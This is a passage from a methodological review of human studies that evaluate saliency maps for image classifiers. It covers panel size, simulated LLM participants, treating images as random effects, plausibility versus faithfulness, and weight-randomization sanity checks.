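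Repeated answers are also more useful than the design effect may suggest, because they show reliably what each participant prefers. If ten dermatologists each choose method A for most of 50 scans, the researcher has ten clear preferences, whereas a single vote from each might have gone the other way on another day. The panel still contains only ten dermatologists, but random variation in their answers is less likely to hide their agreement.

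Small panels are good at finding faults. Suppose 30% of people would misread the colour scale and think that blue marks the important regions. The chance that at least one of five participants makes the mistake is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. One clear case is enough reason to add a legend, and the researcher doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 15% or 45%. Finding rarer problems takes more participants. If only 10% of people would make a mistake, the chance of seeing it in a panel of five is 41%.

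A small study can also help researchers plan a larger one by showing how much people differ and how strongly one person's answers correlate with each other. It is less reliable for estimating the size of the preference, particularly if researchers run the larger study only when the small one is encouraging. It is safer to base the larger study's size on the smallest preference that would change someone's choice of method. If a 55% share wouldn't persuade a hospital to switch and a 70% share would, researchers can choose a panel large enough to detect a 70% share.

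Peters and Carman accept that new technologies often start with small studies, which are cheaper and quicker. Interviews with a few people can also provide details that a large survey would miss. In the ShapBPT study, participants said in conversation that they liked the winning maps for being crisp and free of noise, which is useful to know regardless of the p-values.

### Can AI models stand in for the panel?

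Because studies with people take time and money, several groups have tested whether AI models can predict people's judgments. The most direct test for saliency maps is the PASTA-score, which Kazmierczak and colleagues built from their participants' ratings. An existing model for images and text converts each photograph and its heatmap into a list of numbers, and a small network learns to predict from these numbers the most common rating among five people. The researchers tested the score on photographs and attribution methods that were not in the training data.

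Participants rated whether each explanation matched how they would explain the category. The best version of the model predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.50 to the most common human rating, where 1 means an identical order. A single human annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84, but this figure is inflated because that person's own rating helped determine the most common one. When participants rated whether the explanation was easy to understand, the model's correlation was only 0.25 and the human's was 0.72.

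The PASTA-score appears to measure plausibility. It performed equally well (0.50) whether or not the network received the name of the predicted category, so it may mainly measure how well a heatmap fits the photograph. When the researchers used the score alone to generate maps, ignoring the classifier's output, the maps marked invented regions and left out others. The human ratings have a similar weakness. Participants rated both whether an explanation could be trusted and whether it matched their own, and for nearly every method the two averages were within 0.02 points of each other.

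Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with an earlier benchmark for three methods and described the two rankings as consistent. Both put Guided Backpropagation last, but they disagree about which method is best. The benchmark puts RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, well ahead of Grad-CAM, while the PASTA-score puts Grad-CAM slightly ahead (3.150 to 3.113).

Other researchers give a general-purpose language model the participant's task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others.

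Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. The average rank correlation between the models' results and the human results was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest correlation, 0.88, ahead of the larger GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.5, both with 0.71. The researchers supplied the importance of each feature as text, so none of the five tasks required judging a saliency map as a picture.

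One task involved saliency. People had classified entries in a table of data with no AI advice, with advice and saliency scores, or with advice and similar examples. They did best with examples and worst with saliency scores. All 14 models correlated positively with this order, but only four reproduced it exactly, and nine had a correlation of 0.5. With three conditions, 0.5 means that one neighbouring pair is swapped, and a random order scores at least 0.5 half the time.

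Kenny and colleagues explain when a model should get an order right even if its scores are wrong. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer, provided that their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the average human scores for two explanations, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ are the model's errors, the order is safe when

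$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

The researchers found the models most reliable for very different kinds of explanation with large gaps between them, which a small human panel could also detect. Similar maps with a small gap between them, such as those of Grad-CAM and a refinement of it, are harder to compare, and a model used in place of human participants is most likely to get their order wrong.

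Collecting more answers from a model doesn't show whether people share its ranking, because asking one model the same question 100 times is more like interviewing one person 100 times than recruiting 100 people. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 answers usually produced the same order as the model's full set of answers, which shows only that the model's ranking is stable.

*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) measured how much less AI models' answers vary than people's. Ten people and five models compared 24 pairs of charts and chose the first, the second or "equal". Each model judged every pair repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers. For four of the models, the answers varied less than the panel's on at least 21 of the 24 pairs. A predictor that matched the panel's true level of disagreement would have varied less on about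 11. The fifth model, Phi-4, seemed closer to people, but it misidentified the type of chart or failed to name it in 57% of its answers, so its answers probably varied because of confusion about the charts.

The models also sometimes preferred a different chart from the one most people chose. Nine of the ten people preferred an area chart of video-game sales to a heatmap, while two Claude models chose the heatmap every time. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the models favoured the more precise answer and the people favoured the chart that was easier to read. The models were at least about a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may come closer to human choices. But with only ten people and 24 pairs of charts, the study can't show how any model would judge saliency maps.

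In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue against replacing participants with language models. When they made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning, the models' answers differed from people's, even for a model trained on data from psychological experiments. They recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application. A study of saliency maps would therefore still need a human panel, though if the check succeeded, the model could extend the study to more maps of the same kind.

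Even supporters of simulated participants mostly propose them as an addition to human studies. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare explanations at a scale impractical with people, and treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study. Kenny and colleagues also want simulation to supplement user testing, and suggest trying the most promising methods on people afterwards.

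*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated answers to improve a questionnaire before people see it. In a saliency study, a researcher could use them to check whether "most helpful" and "most accurate" produce different choices, and then test any surprising difference in a human pilot. The paper also cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which different models gave very different answers when given the same written description of a participant. Only one model matched the simple expectation that a question's framing sways economists less than laypeople. A model told to answer as a dermatologist is therefore a poor substitute for a real one.

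## What a handful of images can establish

When researchers report that people prefer one attribution method to another, they usually mean for images in general, not only the ones in their study. The images are therefore a sample, just as the participants are. The four photographs in the ShapBPT study, for instance, are a sample of all the photographs on which someone might use that method.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the difference with an example from brain scanning. A researcher might find that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would rather report that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. But that claim covers thousands of words the participants never read, so it needs evidence that the result doesn't depend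 on these six words.

### Treating the images as fixed

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers routinely tested whether a difference between two kinds of words held across participants, but not whether it held across words. Their analyses treated the words as fixed, as if no other words were of interest, yet they drew conclusions about words in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Judd, Westfall and Kenny found the same problem in social psychology, where a few photographs of faces often represent a whole group of people. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they showed that ignoring the variation between stimuli substantially biases the results.

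Suppose everyone in a study of saliency maps prefers map A on half of all photographs and map B on the other half, so neither method is better overall. A researcher who draws four photographs at random will get an uneven split five times in eight. If three of the four favour A, every participant chooses A three times out of four. Because the participants agree perfectly, a test across people gives a highly significant result for A, and recruiting more people makes this false result look more certain.

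Real images are less extreme, but the error can still be large. Simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that the false positive rate could reach at least ten times the intended level in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues report that the rate often exceeds 50% under realistic conditions.

### How images limit precision

Suppose $n$ people each compare the same $m$ pairs of maps, one pair per image, and we calculate how often they choose A. The variance of this average share has three parts:

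$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

Here $\sigma_P$ measures how much people differ in their overall liking for A, and $\sigma_I$ measures how much A's share differs from image to image. The residual $\sigma_E$ covers everything else, such as one person's dislike of one particular map. Adding people reduces the parts from $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_E$, but only adding images reduces the part from $\sigma_I$.

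Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 for people, 0.25 for images and 0.4 for the residual. With 20 people and four images, the variance is 0.0011 + 0.0156 + 0.0020, so the standard error is 0.137. Most of the uncertainty comes from the images. If A wins 70% of the choices, its true share could easily be below 50%.

A test that compares only the participants' shares leaves out the image term. Everyone saw the same images, so an unlucky set moves all the shares in the same direction, and the test can't detect the shift. The last column of the table shows how often such a test would find a "significant" preference at the 5% level when there is none overall, assuming the differences follow a bell curve.

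| People | Images | True standard error | Standard error without the image term | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.137 | 0.056 | 40% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.126 | 0.018 | 78% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 17% |
| 200 | 40 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 58% |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the precision, while using ten times as many images cuts the standard error by more than half. With 200 answers in total, the standard error would be 0.130 for 50 people judging four images and 0.079 for ten people judging 20 images.

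Using few images also limits a study's chance of detecting a real preference. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014) shows that when everyone responds to the same stimuli, this chance typically levels off below 100% however many people take part. Suppose A's true share in the example above is 65%. Even with an unlimited number of people, a correct test would detect the preference only about one time in seven with four images, and about 96% of the time with 40.

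Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) write in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that many researchers assume enough participants will eventually make up for any weakness in a study. They cite a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

### Lighthouses, dining rooms and deserts

For two attribution methods, the result depends a great deal on the images. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, which calculates the importance of each pixel and then adds up the values within regions that follow the edges in the image. Both methods explained the same network's decisions on 60 photographs. Twenty showed an object (a lighthouse or a windmill), 20 an indoor scene (an office or a dining room) and 20 a landscape (a desert or a wheat field).

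The researchers blacked out everything except the 5% of each photograph that the method marked as most important, instead of showing an ordinary overlay. In the first experiment, 24 people read a category name for one second, then saw one of these segments and pressed a key to say whether it matched. Wrong names could come from any of the other five categories, so people could often rule them out by colour or texture alone. The second experiment, with 24 new people, was harder because a wrong name always came from the same type of image, such as "wheat field" for a desert. Afterwards, 32 of the 48 participants rated how well each segment depicted its category, from 1 to 10.

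Each cell in the table gives the figure for Grad-CAM first and XRAI second.

| Images | Errors, first experiment | Errors, second experiment | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 11.9% / 9.2% | 15.0% / 7.5% | 6.7 / 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 5.4% / 12.5% | 6.0% / 16.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Landscapes | 11.3% / 17.9% | 15.0% / 19.4% | 7.0 / 5.7 |

XRAI's segments were easier to interpret for objects, and Grad-CAM's for scenes. The difference in errors was not significant for objects in the first experiment or for landscapes in the second, but the ratings differed clearly for all three types.

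The segments suggest why. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and missed the top, which distinguishes the two. XRAI tended to pick single objects with clear edges. That works for a windmill, but in an office it might show only the dark rectangle of a computer screen. Grad-CAM was more likely to mark the dishes on a dining table, which make the room recognizable.

The choice of images can therefore determine which method gets the higher average rating. In this study, a third of the photographs showed objects, and Grad-CAM averaged 7.0 to XRAI's 6.3. If slightly more than half had shown objects, with the rest split evenly between indoor scenes and landscapes, XRAI would have had the higher average. XRAI's inventors evaluated it on ImageNet, a popular collection of test photographs that mostly show objects. Müller and colleagues suggest that this is why XRAI's weakness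 on scenes had not been noticed.

Their own conclusion about objects has a similar weakness, because it rests on only two categories, both tall buildings with the most informative part at the top. The researchers acknowledge that Grad-CAM might have done better on objects whose parts are all equally informative, and that XRAI might have done better on rooms that a single item identifies, such as a kitchen with a stove. They also averaged over images in their statistical tests, so the p-values apply only to these 60 photographs. Still, Grad-CAM's disadvantage on objects and XRAI's on indoor scenes appeared on most of the individual images, so other photographs of lighthouses and offices would probably give the same result.

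The 5% cut-off may also matter. When the researchers had the network classify larger segments, XRAI's segments of indoor scenes went from useless at 5% to the best of all at about 25%. People, too, might find the segments clearer if they showed more of the room.

### Seven artworks and 33 people

Stefanie Schneider drew a more optimistic conclusion from even fewer images in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*. Schneider tested seven attribution methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A map for the text "snake", for example, marks the regions that make a painting fit that word.

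Schneider chose seven artworks dating from the Renaissance to the early twentieth century, and two targets in each. Some targets were objects, such as a bridge or sheet music, while one was the adjective "lustful". The 33 participants came from two German universities, and most had only a basic knowledge of art history. For each target, they marked the regions they considered relevant, then ranked the seven maps by how well each matched those regions. The targets and maps appeared in random order.

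CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and Score-CAM had the best average ranks, with gScoreCAM close behind. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and the related LayerCAM were consistently near the bottom. People with basic knowledge liked CLIP Surgery best, which was designed for CLIP, while those with more training slightly preferred LeGrad.

To measure how far the participants agreed on each target, Schneider used Kendall's W. For $k$ methods with mean ranks $\bar r_j$, it is

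$$W=\frac{12}{k^3-k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(\bar r_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Bigr)^2$$

If everyone gives the same ranking, the mean ranks run from 1 to $k$ and W is 1. If people's rankings cancel out, all the mean ranks are equal and W is 0.

Agreement was highest for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* (0.83), followed by the snake in a painting of Adam and Eve (0.71) and the left foot in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (0.62). Agreement was low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx, and no method stood out on either. Someone who had tested only one of these would have found a near-unanimous ranking with the Monet but no winner with "lustful".

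People can agree, giving a high W, and still be wrong. The Ingres painting contains three left feet: Oedipus's, the Sphinx's in the shadows, and a severed one at the lower edge. Most participants apparently marked only the most prominent foot, so they would have agreed in favouring maps that marked that foot. A low W may mean that people disagree about where lust is visible in a picture, or that they find all seven maps equally poor and order them more or less at random.

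Some participants left rankings incomplete. Schneider included everyone who had finished at least four of the 14 tasks, and filled the gaps with a procedure called multivariate imputation by chained equations. It predicts each missing rank from the available ones and repeats this, here 20 times, so that the predictions can adjust to one another. Keeping only people with no gaps would have excluded 37.93% of participants. (That percentage fits 11 people out of 29, but no whole number out of 33, so it may come from a different count.)

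Imputation assumes that the available answers are a good guide to the missing ones. That assumption would be wrong if people skipped maps because they couldn't judge them or thought none deserved a place. However, only 8.86% of the rankings were incomplete, so the gaps probably didn't change the overall order much. Reporting the results with and without the imputed ranks would have shown whether they did.

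Schneider concludes that small studies with people can "support robust comparative evaluation". The evidence is a second test, on nearly 2,000 images from two art collections, ArtDL and IconArt. A computer drew a box around the largest marked region of each map and compared it with a box a person had drawn around the target. The map passed if the overlap was at least 30% of the area the two boxes covered together.

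| Method | Place in the user study | Passed, ArtDL | Passed, IconArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | Top three | 52% | 29% |
| LeGrad | Top three | 44% | 27% |
| Score-CAM | Top three | 36% | 24% |
| gScoreCAM | Close behind | 38% | 23% |
| Grad-CAM | Bottom three | 27% | 14% |
| LayerCAM | Bottom three | 25% | 18% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Bottom three | 24% | 16% |

The same three methods came last in the user study and on both collections. If the rankings were unrelated, the user study and the larger test would have the same bottom three only 1 time in 35, so the match is unlikely to be luck. Seven artworks were enough to separate two groups of methods that performed very differently.

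A handful of images would not be enough to rank methods reliably within a group. CLIP Surgery beat LeGrad on both collections overall, but for the target "baby Jesus" LeGrad passed 77% of the time and CLIP Surgery only 48%. A small study of nativity scenes might well have produced a different winner. LeGrad also ran on a different version of CLIP from the other six methods, so its results partly reflect that network.

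The larger test is also not fully independent of the user study, because a map scores well in both if it marks what a person would mark. In the user study, people compared the maps with regions they had marked themselves, and in the larger test a computer compared them with boxes that other people had drawn. The agreement between the tests shows that the ranking extends to many more artworks, but both rank maps by plausibility, so neither can show whether CLIP used the marked regions.

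### Hand-picked images and correct predictions

Schneider chose the artworks for variety. Researchers who choose images because one method's maps look good on them can make people appear to prefer that method when they don't. With the standard deviation of 0.25 from the earlier example, picking the four most favourable of 20 photographs would turn an even split into a share of about 83% for that method. This can happen unintentionally, because the method's inventor may regard those four as the clearest examples.

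A milder form of selection limits a study to one kind of image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* used 50 photographs from two standard collections, which it describes as both randomly selected and specifically chosen to contain at least two objects. This restriction suited the study's identification task, but the results apply only to photographs with two or more objects.

Judd and colleagues note that researchers who study faces often edit out beards and other distinctive features. This makes the stimuli more alike and the results more precise, but the conclusions then extend only to similarly edited faces. The *Grad-CAM++* study has the same limitation because it used only the five categories its classifier recognised best.

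Including only correct predictions can hide a difference between explanation methods. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of explaining a prediction by showing similar examples. When the model was right, the two groups of participants gave its predictions almost the same average rating for correctness, 4.33 and 4.35. When it was wrong, the group with the new method gave an average of 2.49 and the other group 2.83, so the new method made people more suspicious of the errors. The study didn't test saliency maps, but a preference study of them could miss a difference in the same way.

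Another common choice is to compute the map for the true category even when the model predicted something else. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) objects that this mixes up the model's accuracy with the quality of the explanation. In its example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead. A map for "hammerhead" marks the tiger shark's tail, which suggests the network made the mistake because the tail resembles a hammerhead. A map for "tiger shark" would explain a prediction the network didn't make.

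### Better samples of images

The most direct remedy for hand-picking is to draw the images at random from a stated collection. For *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran and colleagues picked 150 ImageNet categories at random and one random photograph from each. Each of their 43 participants saw 20 of these, so the study covered far more images than any one person judged. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, all 65 students rated maps for ten random images from each of two collections. Twenty images are still a small sample, however many students rate them.

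Random sampling may miss rare but important cases, such as a classifier's errors. Researchers can instead divide the collection into groups, called strata, and sample from each. Zhao and colleagues gave every participant 20 maps that covered the object well, 20 that spilled over it and 20 that covered only part of it. Müller and colleagues used objects, indoor scenes and landscapes as their strata. Without them, the study would have reported only that Grad-CAM was better on average. If the strata are not sampled in their natural proportions, researchers need to reweight the overall average for it to describe typical use.

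Giving each participant different images does not add to anyone's work. In the earlier example, 20 people judged the same four images, with a standard error of 0.137. If each of them judged a different random set of four, the study would cover 80 images and the standard error would fall to 0.063. The simple test across people would also become valid, because an unlucky set would affect only one person's share.

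Judd and colleagues show that giving each person different items always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same items, if the number of answers per person is the same. With 30 people and 15 answers each, this design needs 450 items instead of 15. When that many are hard to find, as may be the case for rare diseases, they suggest a compromise of three groups of ten people, with a different set of 15 items for each group.

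If participants do share images, the analysis should allow for differences between images as well as between people. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each person $i$ and each image $j$ an adjustment of their own:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\mu+p_i+s_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall preference for A, and the model estimates how widely the adjustments $p_i$ and $s_j$ vary. The uncertainty of $\mu$ then includes the variation from sampling both people and images. In studies with ratings, people and images can also differ in how much one method improves on another. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) argues that the model should include all such differences that the design allows.

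Differences between people can be as large as the average effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether a language model's written explanation helped people understand visual explanations. Among 128 participants, the written explanation raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points on average, but the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.49. If the effect follows a bell curve, about a quarter of people would have felt they understood less with the written explanation.

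In the same study, leaving out any single stimulus did not remove the effect. Any preference study with a few images could include this useful check. But the researchers treated the scenarios as fixed, so their test applies only to those scenarios, not to new ones.

A mixed-effects model can't make up for having only four images, because four are too few to estimate reliably how much images vary in general. It also can't account for variation in anything the study has only one example of. Many preference studies explain only one classifier, and adding photographs can't show whether people would prefer the same method's maps of another classifier. Yarkoni argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that this problem limits the generality of psychological results far more than most researchers appreciate.

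## Whether the preferred map describes the model accurately

With enough people and enough images, a study can establish that one saliency map is more popular than another. Researchers often want to conclude that the popular map is also the more accurate account of the model. The objection to this runs as follows:

1. Participants see the photograph, the label and the maps, but not the model's workings.
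2. So their choices can depend only on how the maps look and how well they fit the participants' expectations.
3. So a preference is evidence of faithfulness only where plausible maps also tend to be faithful.

Participants in most preference studies don't know how the model works, but people can learn something about a model from its behaviour. Before Ribeiro and his co-authors showed any maps, nearly half of their students had named snow or background as a possible cue from the husky classifier's predictions alone. Participants have little chance to do this if every photograph comes from a different category and every prediction is correct.

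People can have expectations about models as well as objects. A computer-vision researcher who knows that classifiers often exploit backgrounds may choose the map that highlights snow in the background. That choice reflects knowledge of classifiers in general, but not of the particular model being explained.

Explanations may also impress people regardless of their content. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which highlighted words raised trust in a model's predictions even when the highlighting was random. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations by swapping them between cases. Average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with a text about the case and 3.90 with a text about a different case. The difference between the two kinds of text was not significant, but neither was the difference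 between a text about a different case and no text (p = 0.051).

How much a preference reveals about faithfulness depends on how often the model relies on what people expect. Suppose that participants choose the more plausible of two maps with probability $p$, and that the more plausible map is also the more faithful one on a fraction $q$ of photographs. The chance that a vote goes to the more faithful map is then

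$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 80% and $q$ is 90%, the more faithful map gets 74% of the votes. If $q$ is 50%, it gets 50%, however strongly people prefer the plausible map. Even when $q$ is 90%, on the other 10% of photographs, where the model is doing something unexpected, 80% of the votes go to the less faithful map.

Nobody knows $q$ in general. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that human knowledge about a picture is independent of the model, which may rely on textures or on quirks of its training data. Müller and colleagues compared how well people and a network could classify image segments, some selected by attribution methods and others by people. People and the network largely agreed on the segments selected by attribution methods, but disagreed strikingly on those selected by people.

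### An outline drawn without the model

Suppose a researcher adds to a study an outline of the animal that an assistant traced by hand without running the classifier. It would probably do well, because people tend to judge whether a map is accurate by whether it covers the object, avoids everything else and has the right shape. But its success would not be evidence of how the classifier works. The outline might happen to be accurate, if the classifier used the whole animal, but people would have voted the same way if the classifier had used the snow in the background.

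Two classifiers might both label a photograph of a wolf in snow as "wolf", one because of the muzzle and ears and the other because of the snow. One panel of participants chooses whether a map outlining the wolf or a map highlighting the snow better explains the first classifier, and a new panel does the same for the second. Both panels see identical screens, so we should expect the same result from both. If 85% of each panel choose the outline, then 85% pick the better map for the first classifier and 15% do for the second. The average is 50%, the same as choosing at random.

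A real attribution method would draw a different map for each classifier, so participants would see different screens. But the information about the classifiers would come from the method's calculations, and a vote could confirm it only if plausible maps were already known to be accurate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows how to check such maps without a vote. The researchers used pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. They could then check whether each map marked the object its network was trained to classify. A participant who didn't know each network's task could not have checked this.

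A real program called an edge detector produces a similar outline by marking sharp changes in an image, and it needs neither a model nor training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looked strikingly similar to the maps of some attribution methods. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) concludes that visual inspection can't distinguish an edge detector's output from a map that depends on the model.

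A neater map can be less accurate, even when both maps come from genuine methods. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps that fitted the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. The researchers judged the broader maps more accurate because their network combines evidence from the whole hand. They did not ask people which of these maps they preferred, but participants in the original *Grad-CAM++* study chose Grad-CAM++ about twice as often as Grad-CAM.

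### How people read a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose an account of what people do with a map. People first assume that an AI will classify a picture as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would give themselves for each possible label, and move towards the label whose imagined map is more similar. For a choice between "wolf" and "husky", the theory amounts to

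$$\frac{P(\text{wolf}\mid\text{map})}{P(\text{husky}\mid\text{map})}=\frac{P(\text{wolf})}{P(\text{husky})}\,e^{\lambda(s_{\text{wolf}}-s_{\text{husky}})}$$

Here $s_{\text{wolf}}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the map on the screen and the one the person would give for "wolf", and $\lambda$ measures how strongly people react to similarity.

How much a viewer learns from an accurate map depends on what they already had in mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the classifier said "wolf", and then sees the map of the snow, which shows exactly what the classifier used. If they would have marked the face for either animal, the two similarities are equally low and the estimate stays at 30%, so they learn nothing from the map. If they associate wolves with snow, the similarities might be 0.5 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky", and with $\lambda=5$ the estimate rises to 76%.

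Yang and his co-authors tested the theory on 89 photographs, 30 that the classifier had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled incorrectly. Participants saw the true label and one wrong label, and guessed which of the two the classifier had chosen. Of these participants, 41 guessed without maps and 46 guessed with them. To make the comparison maps, 65 other people marked the regions important for the true labels and 72 marked those important for the wrong ones.

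Without maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the classifier was right, although it was right on only a third of these photographs. With maps, their guesses were about 14 percentage points more accurate where the classifier was wrong and about 3 points less accurate where it was right. The average gain was 8 points, but people did worse with the map on 33 of the 89 photographs.

The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's performance. Part of that correlation comes from the starting assumption, since people who expect the classifier to be right will do well on the photographs it got right. But the full theory predicted people's answers significantly better than the starting assumption alone, so the comparison of maps helps explain some of those answers.

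The comparison maps may be more uniform than people's expectations. The researchers dropped 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels because their drawings differed too much from the consensus, which they took as a sign of inattention. Some of those people may instead have had unusual ideas about what matters. The researchers also asked people drawing for the true label only to "enclose" the named object, so the typical comparison map was an outline.

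The experiment asked people to predict labels, not to choose a favourite map. If people compare maps with their own in both tasks, though, the theory explains why a traced outline should win a preference study. This comparison can also be useful, because people can infer from a badly fitting map that the classifier chose a different label. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with 631 participants, in which maps made people more willing to consider that the AI had got an easy picture wrong. People who are only asked which map they prefer have no reason to draw that conclusion, and they may just vote against the map.

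### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether popular attribution methods depend on the model at all. They replaced a network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, with random numbers. They started at the output and worked down layer by layer, recomputing the map at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change.

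| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | They changed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | They stayed almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times pixel values | They looked similar, but positive and negative values were mixed up |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Viewers could still make out the bird from a photograph in the method's map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, even though a rank correlation with the original map that took account of signs had already fallen to zero.

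In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. It reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero, much as it had for a properly trained network. People tend to like crisp maps like these, and a participant could not have noticed that the network had learned nothing useful.

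Later work has made the tests look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out a flaw in how the tests measure change. A common measure of similarity between the old map $A$ and the new map $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of random dots have a covariance near zero, so the measure rates them as very different and the method passes. A method that drew random dots without looking at the model would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

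An accurate map should also stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether they are trained or random, so the map should leave the lake blank in both cases. In some networks, shortcut connections carry signals around the randomized layer, so the output barely changes and the map shouldn't change much either.

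A conflict with another kind of test prompted this critique. Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's output. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of the result from scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome of scrambling depends on the task, and that both methods passed on its pictures with two objects. The result for Guided Grad-CAM is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which its maps helped workers tell which of two objects a map was for, something that maps with no information about the model could hardly have done.

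Researchers still use the scrambling test, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as one diagnostic among several and cites its shortcomings. One of the methods it examines, SplitLRP, gave nearly identical maps before and after scrambling, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. Failing the test in this way needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove on its own that a method is worthless, and passing doesn't prove that a method is accurate. The criticisms of the test don't undermine the 2018 study's finding that people looking at a map often can't tell whether a trained or a scrambled network produced it.

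### Training maps to match human attention

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, deliberately made maps more plausible and measured how this affected their faithfulness. Their method, HAG-XAI, uses the same inputs as Grad-CAM, the network's internal grids and their gradients. It has eight adjustable numbers that control how heavily to weight positive and negative values and how much to blur the result. Training sets these numbers so that the maps resemble records of where people looked, and the training goal doesn't reward faithfulness.

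The researchers tried this on image classifiers and object detectors. For the classifiers, the eye-tracking data came from people who named the object in a photograph or explained its label. For the detectors, which have to find each object as well as name it, the data came from people searching street scenes for vehicles. The researchers measured a saliency map's plausibility by its similarity to the human attention maps, and its faithfulness by deleting or inserting the pixels it marked most strongly.

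For classifiers, the trained maps were more plausible but slightly less faithful in most comparisons. For detectors, they were more plausible and mostly more faithful. The journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds that user trust rose in both cases.

| Model | Plausibility | Trust | Faithfulness |
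|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Object detectors | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Users trusted the trained maps more whether or not the maps had become more accurate, so their trust couldn't show whether accuracy had improved. For classifiers, the result is a mild version of what Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

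The difference seems to come from what people and models look at. The human attention maps explained the classifiers less faithfully than Grad-CAM's maps did. They explained the detectors more faithfully than maps from existing methods in most cases, even though the people searching for vehicles knew nothing about the detectors. This resembles the thought experiment with the outline, except that here the map made without the model was more faithful. Detectors have to locate vehicles, as the participants did, and the existing methods were poorly suited to detectors, so their maps were easy to improve on.

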